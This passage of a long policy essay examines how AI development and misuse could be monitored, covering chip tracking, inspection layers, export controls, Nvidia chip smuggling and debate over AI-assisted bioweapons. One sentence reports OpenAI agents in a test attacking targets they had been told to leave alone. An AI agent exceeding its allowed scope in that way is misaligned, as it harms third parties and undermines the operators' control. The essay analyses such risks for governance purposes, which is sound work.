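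These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. If a government is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that it holds 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also use production figures to set a rough ceiling on the number of hidden chips. The world has about 20.2 million leading AI chips, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI has located far fewer chips, having identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the total.

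By a rough calculation, a site at the bottom of the range from 10,000 to 100,000 chips could have trained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in under two weeks. An H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision usual for training, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand of them would then perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

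Today's leading models need much more computation. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and Epoch AI says the amount grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, training a leading model in 2026 would take about two years on 10,000 H100s but only ten weeks on 100,000. A government with a secret site at the lower end of the range would keep falling further behind, while one at the upper end might keep up for a while.

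Some proposed limits are far too low for satellites to help enforce. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to halt progress towards superintelligence, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They would also ban keeping more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. That is about one six-hundredth of the 10,000 chips that outsiders can usually find.

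### Following chips from the factory

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret buildings, partly because small sites are hard to find. Inspectors would register each chip at one of the few factories that make them, follow it to a declared data centre and check that it stayed there. They could start with existing methods by visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras.

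Future chips might allow their location to be checked remotely. Servers around the world would send a chip signals and work out roughly where it was from how long it took to reply. This would be less intrusive than a site visit and could keep the exact location private, but the chips would need much better protection against tampering.

Tracking works best for unsold chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible because the supply chain is narrow, but they regard the chips already in circulation as the weak point. This problem will shrink a little as those chips wear out or become outdated. But developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of compute, so an old chip may remain useful for longer than its age suggests.

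### What inspectors could check with access

A chip register shows how much computing a country could do, but inspectors need access to records, machines or people to learn what the country is actually doing with its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a government that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. It treats satellite images only as a supplement.

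| Layer | What it would do | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep traces of each chip's work for confidential analysis | Some versions exist, but they are not secure enough |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs new devices that both sides have vetted |
| Sensors such as power meters | Check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | Has unsolved technical problems |
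| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies in their accounts | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence by spying | Exists already, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The power-meter layer resembles nuclear inspectors' bookkeeping. A data centre would log its jobs, and inspectors would rerun parts of some jobs on computers that both sides trusted, to check the log's accuracy. They would then use the power readings to estimate the total work the chips had done. If the logged jobs accounted for all of that work, none of it could have gone to a secret training run.

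Experts disagree about how soon such checks could work. Baker and colleagues think a government could probably get round the chip and device layers until there is substantial further research. Scher and Thiergart say most of the mechanisms they studied need years of development, although engineers could probably design and test one type of add-on device in less than two years. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, even assuming developers can spread training over many small sites. Expert estimates in the UN brief range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

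The three optimistic reports share contributors, so their agreement should count for less than three separate opinions. Miles Brundage worked on both the Baker and Harack reports, and Aaron Scher helped write the Harack report and another with Thiergart. They know the subject well. The five years also start only when a serious effort begins, and many of the devices do not exist yet.

### A duty to declare training runs

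Daley's imagined agreement between the United States and China shows how these checks might work together. Each government would require its AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to declare any training run above an agreed size before starting it, and to keep records that are hard to alter. A joint secretariat would compare these records with the chip register and ask for access when it found a discrepancy. The agreement would only make surprises less likely, without requiring either side to limit its models.

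Suppose China declared a 60-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a site with 100,000 registered H100s. On the assumptions used above, the chips could perform about twice that many operations in that time. The secretariat would want to know how the other half of their capacity was used. The chips might have been idle or serving ordinary customers. They might also have been analysing intercepted messages for an intelligence agency, which China would be very reluctant to explain, just as the United States would be about a site in Texas.

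Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), and Daley applies their argument to AI. A state will trust an agreement only if it can see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure one side without endangering the other, and often no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War, when fear of spying complicated the 1963 dispute over inspections.

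Monitoring data centres can expose sensitive information. A register of chip locations for inspectors also gives a rival's air force a list of targets. Usage records might reveal how much computing the armed forces do, or how close a company is to its next model. And unlike enrichment plants, large data centres serve much of the ordinary economy, so an inspector could learn a good deal about businesses unrelated to the agreement.

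Baker et al. and Harack et al. want to reduce what inspectors see. Computers that both sides had examined would analyse the records and report only whether the records show compliance with the rules. A neutral data centre guarded by both sides could do the most sensitive work. If this worked, it would provide the safe level of access that Coe and Vaynman say is usually missing. But each government would have to believe that the other had hidden nothing in the equipment, and examining a modern chip closely enough to check this is a research problem.

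Better devices would not be enough without political interest. Panda and McKeon (2026) argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI. Daley accepts that a country hoping to turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage has little reason to warn its rival. The agreement makes most sense when neither side expects to stay ahead for long.

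### Whether anyone can verify software

Some researchers doubt that arms control methods can transfer to AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, American inspectors used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz say no comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists "verification impossibility" among the reasons why AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

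Whether they are right depends on what the inspectors are trying to verify. The number of chips in a building and the power they use are physical quantities that anyone with access can measure. "Impossibility" is therefore too strong for a rule about the size of training runs, even if hidden sites leave some doubt. Checking which program ran on the chips is harder, but rerunning samples of the declared work would at least give inspectors an objective comparison.

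Fujimoto and Benz make a much stronger case about judging whether a model is dangerous. Researchers cannot yet determine a model's abilities or intentions from its parameters with enough certainty to settle a dispute between governments. Behavioural tests help, but Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as still in its early stages. Baker and colleagues also concede that a country could comply fully with a technical rule without the rule making anyone safer. For example, a limit on training size is useful only while size is a reasonable guide to danger.

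Harack and colleagues argue, in reply to the sceptics, that digital verification already works globally, because cryptography lets strangers exchange messages and payments safely over the internet. This shows that cryptography can prove certain things without revealing a computer's secrets. But a bank wants to prove that its website is genuine, whereas a government breaking an agreement would want to deceive the inspectors. Cryptography on declared machines also provides no information about undeclared ones.

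### Export controls and smuggling

No such agreement exists, so governments rely mainly on export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Its latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. The government chose these countries because of the risk that buyers there would pass the chips on.

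The rule also covers data centres outside China that provide significant amounts of compute to Chinese companies. When a company in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia, no chips enter China for customs officers to inspect. The rule treats this remote access much like an export. Enforcement will depend on data centres knowing their customers and those customers' owners, as it does for banks and DNA suppliers. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or end the access.

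Smuggling has already weakened the controls on AI chips. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had long denied this. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and said it could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain. He also promised stronger safeguards, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

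Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. NPR reports that Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to inspect some of the chips in its data centres, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A customer's reluctance to allow inspections is a warning sign, and Nvidia was well placed to notice it. But Nvidia also earned money from each sale, so it had a reason not to investigate too closely.

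The scale of the smuggling is uncertain. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research company, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At about one kilowatt per H100, that would be roughly 1.5 million H100s, though newer chips draw more power. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute only 1.12 million leading AI chips to China. The two counts may cover different periods and types of chip, but the gap suggests that a register of first buyers can be badly wrong about where chips end up.

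Remote access may matter as much as smuggling. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). SemiAnalysis says the November rule has already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business. If that is right, the rule is affecting behaviour before its main deadline, but the figure does not measure how much of that business would have been harmful.

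On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

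The Chinese draft would control companies that set up restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers. That exemption is sensible because published files can't be recalled, but it leaves out models that anyone can already download and retrain. The American and Chinese measures give each government more control over its own exporters, but neither lets the other country's inspectors see what the chips are used for.

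### What chip monitoring misses

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, but most of the harms in the earlier cases took far less computing. The hacker who broke into about 100 companies spent only $5,000 on AI, a good home computer could run a highly persuasive chatbot, and Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' software proposed its toxic molecules within hours. Chip registers and satellites would not have detected any of these uses.

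Such activity can become detectable again when it is large enough. Someone who wanted to run hundreds of thousands of AI agents at once would need a large data centre or a very large account with a company that owns one. Cloud companies can see a customer's bill and overall use even if they do not read the customer's data, and they could be required to report unusual growth. But the attack on 1,200 websites shows that a damaging campaign can stay well below any level of use that would look unusual.

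Copying a model takes hardly any compute, and adapting one usually takes much less than training it did. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a separate, lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for further training of existing models. On the earlier assumptions, a hundred H100s would take about a month to reach that limit, so many smaller changes would stay well under it. For example, removing a model's tendency to refuse requests takes much less compute than teaching it chemistry.

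Specialised biological models can also be small. Google DeepMind says it trained AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors over a few weeks. A 2023 American executive order allowed for this by requiring developers to report biological models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of the threshold for general models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AlphaFold 2 would probably have fallen below even the lower threshold. For such models, screening DNA orders is a more promising safeguard than counting chips, because a protein design cannot cause harm until someone makes the protein.

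Open-weight models limit how long monitoring the leading developers remains useful. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The real lag may be longer, because benchmarks measure only part of what a model can do. Developers could also decide to stop publishing their weights. But Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 even though filtering its training data had removed little of its hacking ability. If that pattern continues, a government that detects a dangerous new ability in a leading model may have only months to repair software, tighten DNA screening or warn banks before anyone can download a similar model.

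## How the cases compare, and where no physical checkpoint exists

Training a leading AI model requires a building that outsiders can find, but most harmful uses of a finished model do not require one. The other threats vary just as widely in the physical traces they leave. The table compares ten cases by what physical things each requires, whether outsiders can tell what those things are for, who can get close enough to check, and whether detection comes before the harm. Scam compounds have their own row because they leave far more physical evidence than other financial crime.

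| Case | What must exist | Can outsiders tell what it is for? | Who can get close enough? | In time? | Regime in force | What monitoring has caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb material | Enrichment plant, or reactor and separation plant | Partly, with samples and records | Inspectors, unless the state refuses | Usually, if inspectors have access | Non-Proliferation Treaty safeguards | Undeclared uranium traces in Iran, but not Iraq's programme before 1991 |
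| Nuclear tests | Underground explosion | Usually, unless it is very small | Foreign sensors need no access; inspectors have none | After the explosion | Working sensor network; treaty not in force | All six declared North Korean tests |
| Training leading AI models | Tens of thousands of chips | They can find the site but not see the work | Owners and their governments | Possibly, before training ends | National export controls | Suspected smuggling, after the sale |
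| Chemical weapons | Ingredients and a place to process them | Often not, because industry uses similar plants | Inspectors at declared plants, police elsewhere | For declared stockpiles, but not in Ghouta or Tokyo | Chemical Weapons Convention | Gaps in Syria's declaration |
| State biological programmes | Laboratories, often fermenters | Rarely | No international inspectors | Years late in the Soviet case | Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing through the treaty; a defector exposed the Soviet programme |
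| Scam compounds | Buildings, power and thousands of workers | Fairly easily | Satellites; police with local help | After the fraud begins | Policing and sanctions | Dozens of sites, though much of the work moves |
| Small biological efforts | A room, basic equipment, often ordered DNA | From the DNA sequence, but not from the room | DNA suppliers | Before delivery, if the supplier screens | Mostly voluntary screening | No publicly known attack; 36 of 38 suppliers failed a 2023 test |
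| Influence operations | A computer, sometimes SIM cards | Platforms sometimes can | Platforms and phone companies | Often after people see the posts | EU platform rules, British SIM farm ban | Networks of fake accounts |
| Market manipulation and theft | A computer and an account | From trading or payment records | Exchanges, banks, regulators | Trading halts are fast, investigations slow | Market and money-laundering rules | A trader linked to the 2010 crash, almost five years later |
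| Cyberattacks | An ordinary computer | From security logs or AI account records | Victims and AI companies | Often after intruders get in | Voluntary UN norms, some export controls | A 2025 espionage campaign, after some thefts |

The rows are ordered roughly from the most physical evidence to the least. Threats near the top require a state to have something rare that takes years to build or causes tremors in other countries, while those near the bottom require only things that millions of people own. Monitoring also shifts from international inspectors to private companies, which mostly see only their own customers or computers.

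Size does not explain the whole order, since the huge Soviet biological programme was harder to recognise than a single nuclear explosion.

The pattern has two large exceptions. Nuclear inspectors have the best tools of anyone in the table, but they have not checked Iran's highly enriched uranium since June 2025 because Iran will not let them in. Online fraud ought to be near the bottom, but its organisers have so far needed large, visible compounds. A threat's place in the table can change, because inspectors can lose access in a day and fraud organisers can stop needing compounds.

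### Why rare threats produce false alarms

A check that works well on a short list of suspects may be nearly useless on a large population. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose DNA suppliers receive a million orders a year, of which ten are hostile, and a screening check catches 95% of hostile orders but also flags 1% of innocent ones. On average it would flag 9.5 hostile orders and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

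Suppose intelligence officers are looking for one secret weapons plant and have narrowed the search to twenty sites. With the same error rates, the check would have a 95% chance of flagging the plant and would wrongly flag, on average, 0.19 of the other nineteen sites. Over many such searches, about five alarms in six would be real. The check is as accurate as before but has far fewer innocent sites to flag by mistake. With only twenty sites, inspectors could also visit them all.

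Screening DNA orders is practical and searching for small laboratories is not, even if both checks make mistakes at the same rate, because false alarms in screening are easier to resolve. At half an hour each, ten thousand of them would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly three biologists working full time for a year, which may be tolerable. The same number of false alarms in a search for laboratories could mean ten thousand police raids on rented rooms, which would be intolerable.

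The true number of hostile orders could be well below ten. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, as saying "most people don't want to do terrorism", and notes that those who do rarely have the necessary biological expertise. If one order in a million were hostile, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real. Staff who have dismissed thousands of false alarms may well dismiss the real one.

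One remedy is to pool warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, each of which may see only noise in its own data. An August report from RAND, an American policy research organisation, proposes this, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Suppose an AI company in the invented example ran an equally accurate check on the same customers. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, both would flag about nine of the ten hostile customers and only 100 innocent ones. One joint alarm in twelve would then be real, instead of one in a thousand.

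In practice, mistakes would overlap much more than that. A vaccine researcher may both ask a chatbot about dangerous viruses and order pieces of their DNA, so both checks could wrongly flag the same person. Sharing data about customers also reduces their privacy, and it misses anyone who uses a downloaded model. Pooling the data would probably still help, but less than calculated.

Searching for a threat's physical footprint is of little use when the footprint is small and common. Investigators need something more specific, such as a DNA sequence, a customer whose story does not make sense, or a tip from someone who knows the group.

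### Will the physical limits last?

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks AI can remove the need for uranium or plutonium. The dispute is mainly about biology and, to a lesser extent, chemistry, where knowledge accounts for more of the difficulty.

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the spread of dangerous AI systems, argues that AI will help most with weapons "whose costs are mostly bounded by technical expertise". Its main example is Aum Shinrikyo's harmless anthrax, which better advice might have prevented. But the essay goes too far in claiming that technical help would have made the group's weapons "many orders of magnitude more lethal", since Aum's trained chemists still had leaks and accidents.

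Bajema and Zarka think the essential barriers remain. A design that works in simulation may fail in an experiment, and a successful experiment may be hard to scale up. They also doubt that many attackers would want AI's help with such weapons, because most attackers stick to familiar methods, and conventional weapons are easier to get and control. That is a good reason to expect few attempts, but it doesn't show that those attempts would keep failing.

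Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, worry about the cost of preparing for the wrong threat. They note that hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia is using chloropicrin, a toxic chemical, in Ukraine. They want a proper threat assessment before hypothetical dangers take priority over existing ones. This is reasonable advice about budgets, but past attacks are a weaker guide to future ones if AI changes who can carry out an attack.

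#### How much of the skill is hard to learn

Much of the argument about biology concerns tacit knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes from the existing evidence that AI does help, but mostly with digital tasks, and that hands-on work remains a substantial barrier. Active Site's 2025 trial, the largest public test of such work, found no clear benefit from AI in completing the core tasks.

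The full results are less one-sided. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of the internet group. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though it was one of several comparisons. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell over the weeks.

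In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of one of the trial's tasks. The original count suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen suitable materials but only 12 of them had succeeded, so the other 44 appeared to have failed for lack of laboratory skill. The researchers checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. So 27 of the 44 had made the kind of planning mistake that good advice could have prevented. The researchers say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors behind these mistakes.

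This weakens the case that tacit knowledge is the main barrier, but it does not show how the 27 would have done with better advice. Some might still have failed in the lab, as the researchers acknowledge.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" lumps together very different skills. Beginners can learn basic techniques within weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They believe the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills. They cite an estimate that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, which suggests that such skills are common. The estimate is also evidence for the sceptics, because almost none of those graduates have tried to make a weapon. All three also work at SecureBio, and one helped write the new analysis of the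 trial, so the two articles are not independent.

#### Materials, equipment and scale

Jason Kaelber, who works on both AI-assisted bioengineering and natural viruses, takes a middle position in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026). Kaelber says the share of computer-designed proteins that work in one kind of task rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025. A small team can now make progress that once required far more testing, and Kaelber expects the necessary team size and budget to keep falling. But Kaelber says that AI cannot invent an entirely new virus, and that nobody can manufacture one without vital supplies.

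Remotely operated laboratories could reduce the need for both skill and equipment, and *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) warns that current biosecurity policy does not address their use with capable AI models. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), these laboratories are better suited to work that a customer can specify as a series of standard operations than to work that requires improvisation or delicate handling by an expert. Their operators can refuse a job, but *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that securing the laboratories may not be enough if customers can send the same request to unregulated equipment elsewhere.

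#### What evidence would change minds

The most useful test would be to repeat the 2025 trial with current models. If beginners with AI completed the whole sequence several times as often as those without it, people who rely on tacit knowledge as a safeguard would have to reconsider. If the two groups still finished at similar rates, even with enough practice and better advice, people who think AI weakens that safeguard would have to explain why.

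Such a trial cannot settle whether the need for materials would still hold an attacker back. Authorised buyers could test that by using AI to try to obtain harmless substitutes for controlled goods, much as the MIT researchers tested DNA suppliers. Repeated success would show that supply controls are weaker than the sceptics assume, while consistent refusals would be good evidence that the controls still work. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that people with modest scientific training produced much stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had a leading AI model, but written plans are weaker evidence because nobody in such a study has to persuade a real supplier.

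Both sides would also benefit from better records of failed plots, which could show whether attackers lacked knowledge, materials or patience. The University of Maryland keeps a database of attempts by non-state groups to use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Arnold and Mauroni report that the US government stopped funding it in 2024, and that the team still collects data but can no longer maintain the database properly.

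On current evidence, the knowledge barrier in biology is already shrinking, while the materials barrier is eroding more slowly. How long the materials barrier lasts depends partly on policy, because a DNA supplier that stops screening orders removes an obstacle even if AI does not advance.

### Harms with no physical checkpoint

Most cyberattacks, market manipulation and cryptocurrency thefts need no special material, run on common hardware and take effect before an inspector could arrive. A government can keep chemical weapons inspectors outside a suspected site for up to 108 hours, while the intruder that Unit 42 investigated needed less than ten hours to breach a company's network. Influence operations can take weeks, but an inspector would still have nothing in particular to look for.

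Five other kinds of barrier remain. They differ in who runs them and in whether they still work against someone using an open-weight model.

| Barrier | Who runs it | What it can stop | Does it survive open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | AI developers | Misuse of models on their own computers | No |
| Identity checks | Banks, platforms, phone companies | Anonymous or invented customers | Yes, though AI improves forgeries |
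| Records | Exchanges, platforms, victims | Repeat attacks, more often than first ones | Mostly, but developers lose sight of users |
| Repair | Software makers and computer owners | Attacks through known flaws | Yes |
| Resilience | Whoever runs the target | Part of the damage | Yes |

Controlling access to models can stop an attack at the earliest stage, and only a few companies have to do it for the strongest models. But open weights defeat this barrier more completely than any other. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* adds that an attacker might steal a model. Kaelber expects stronger safeguards on leading models to do more against cyberattacks than against biological threats. This is plausible as long as open models lag behind the leading ones.

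Developers also decide for themselves how strictly to control access. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that no law required Anthropic to block the five cases of worrying biological research it disclosed in September 2026. Kaelber notes that the users in those cases had hidden their countries.

Identity checks work best where the attacker needs an account, as a money launderer does at a bank. They don't catch a hacker who breaks in from outside, because the hacker never becomes the victim's customer. The checks also don't help when an AI system exceeds its instructions. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI knew who was running the test. Its agents still attacked targets they had been told to leave alone, according to Honigsbaum (2026) in *Regulate or die!*.

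Even if an attacker uses an open-weight model, records remain available when someone other than the attacker keeps them. For example, an exchange logs an order regardless of which model placed it. But records mostly help after an attack, by showing investigators what happened and letting other organisations look for the same attacker.

Repair depends on computer owners installing the fix, and it has no real equivalent for influence operations. Deleting a false post does not undo its effect on people who have already read it.

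Resilience means limiting the damage and recovering quickly, for example with backup copies of data or automatic trading halts. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call their strategy for biological threats "deterrence by resilience", reasoning that an attack is less tempting if it will achieve little. How well that works depends on the attacker. According to ScholarPeer, the RAND report sorts potential biological attackers into six types and finds that ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. Resilience would still save lives if such groups attacked, even if it failed to deter them. Resilience helps less against data theft, because a backup cannot make stolen files secret again.

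Some of the worst digital attacks would also have to involve a physical system. 80,000 Hours considers a cyberattack unlikely to threaten humanity's survival by itself, and worries more that one could give attackers access to nuclear or biological weapons. The attacker's laptop may be impossible to find, but the owners of a missile system or high-security laboratory know where their facility is. They can keep its most dangerous controls off the internet and require two people to approve any critical action. These safeguards apply whichever AI model the attacker uses.
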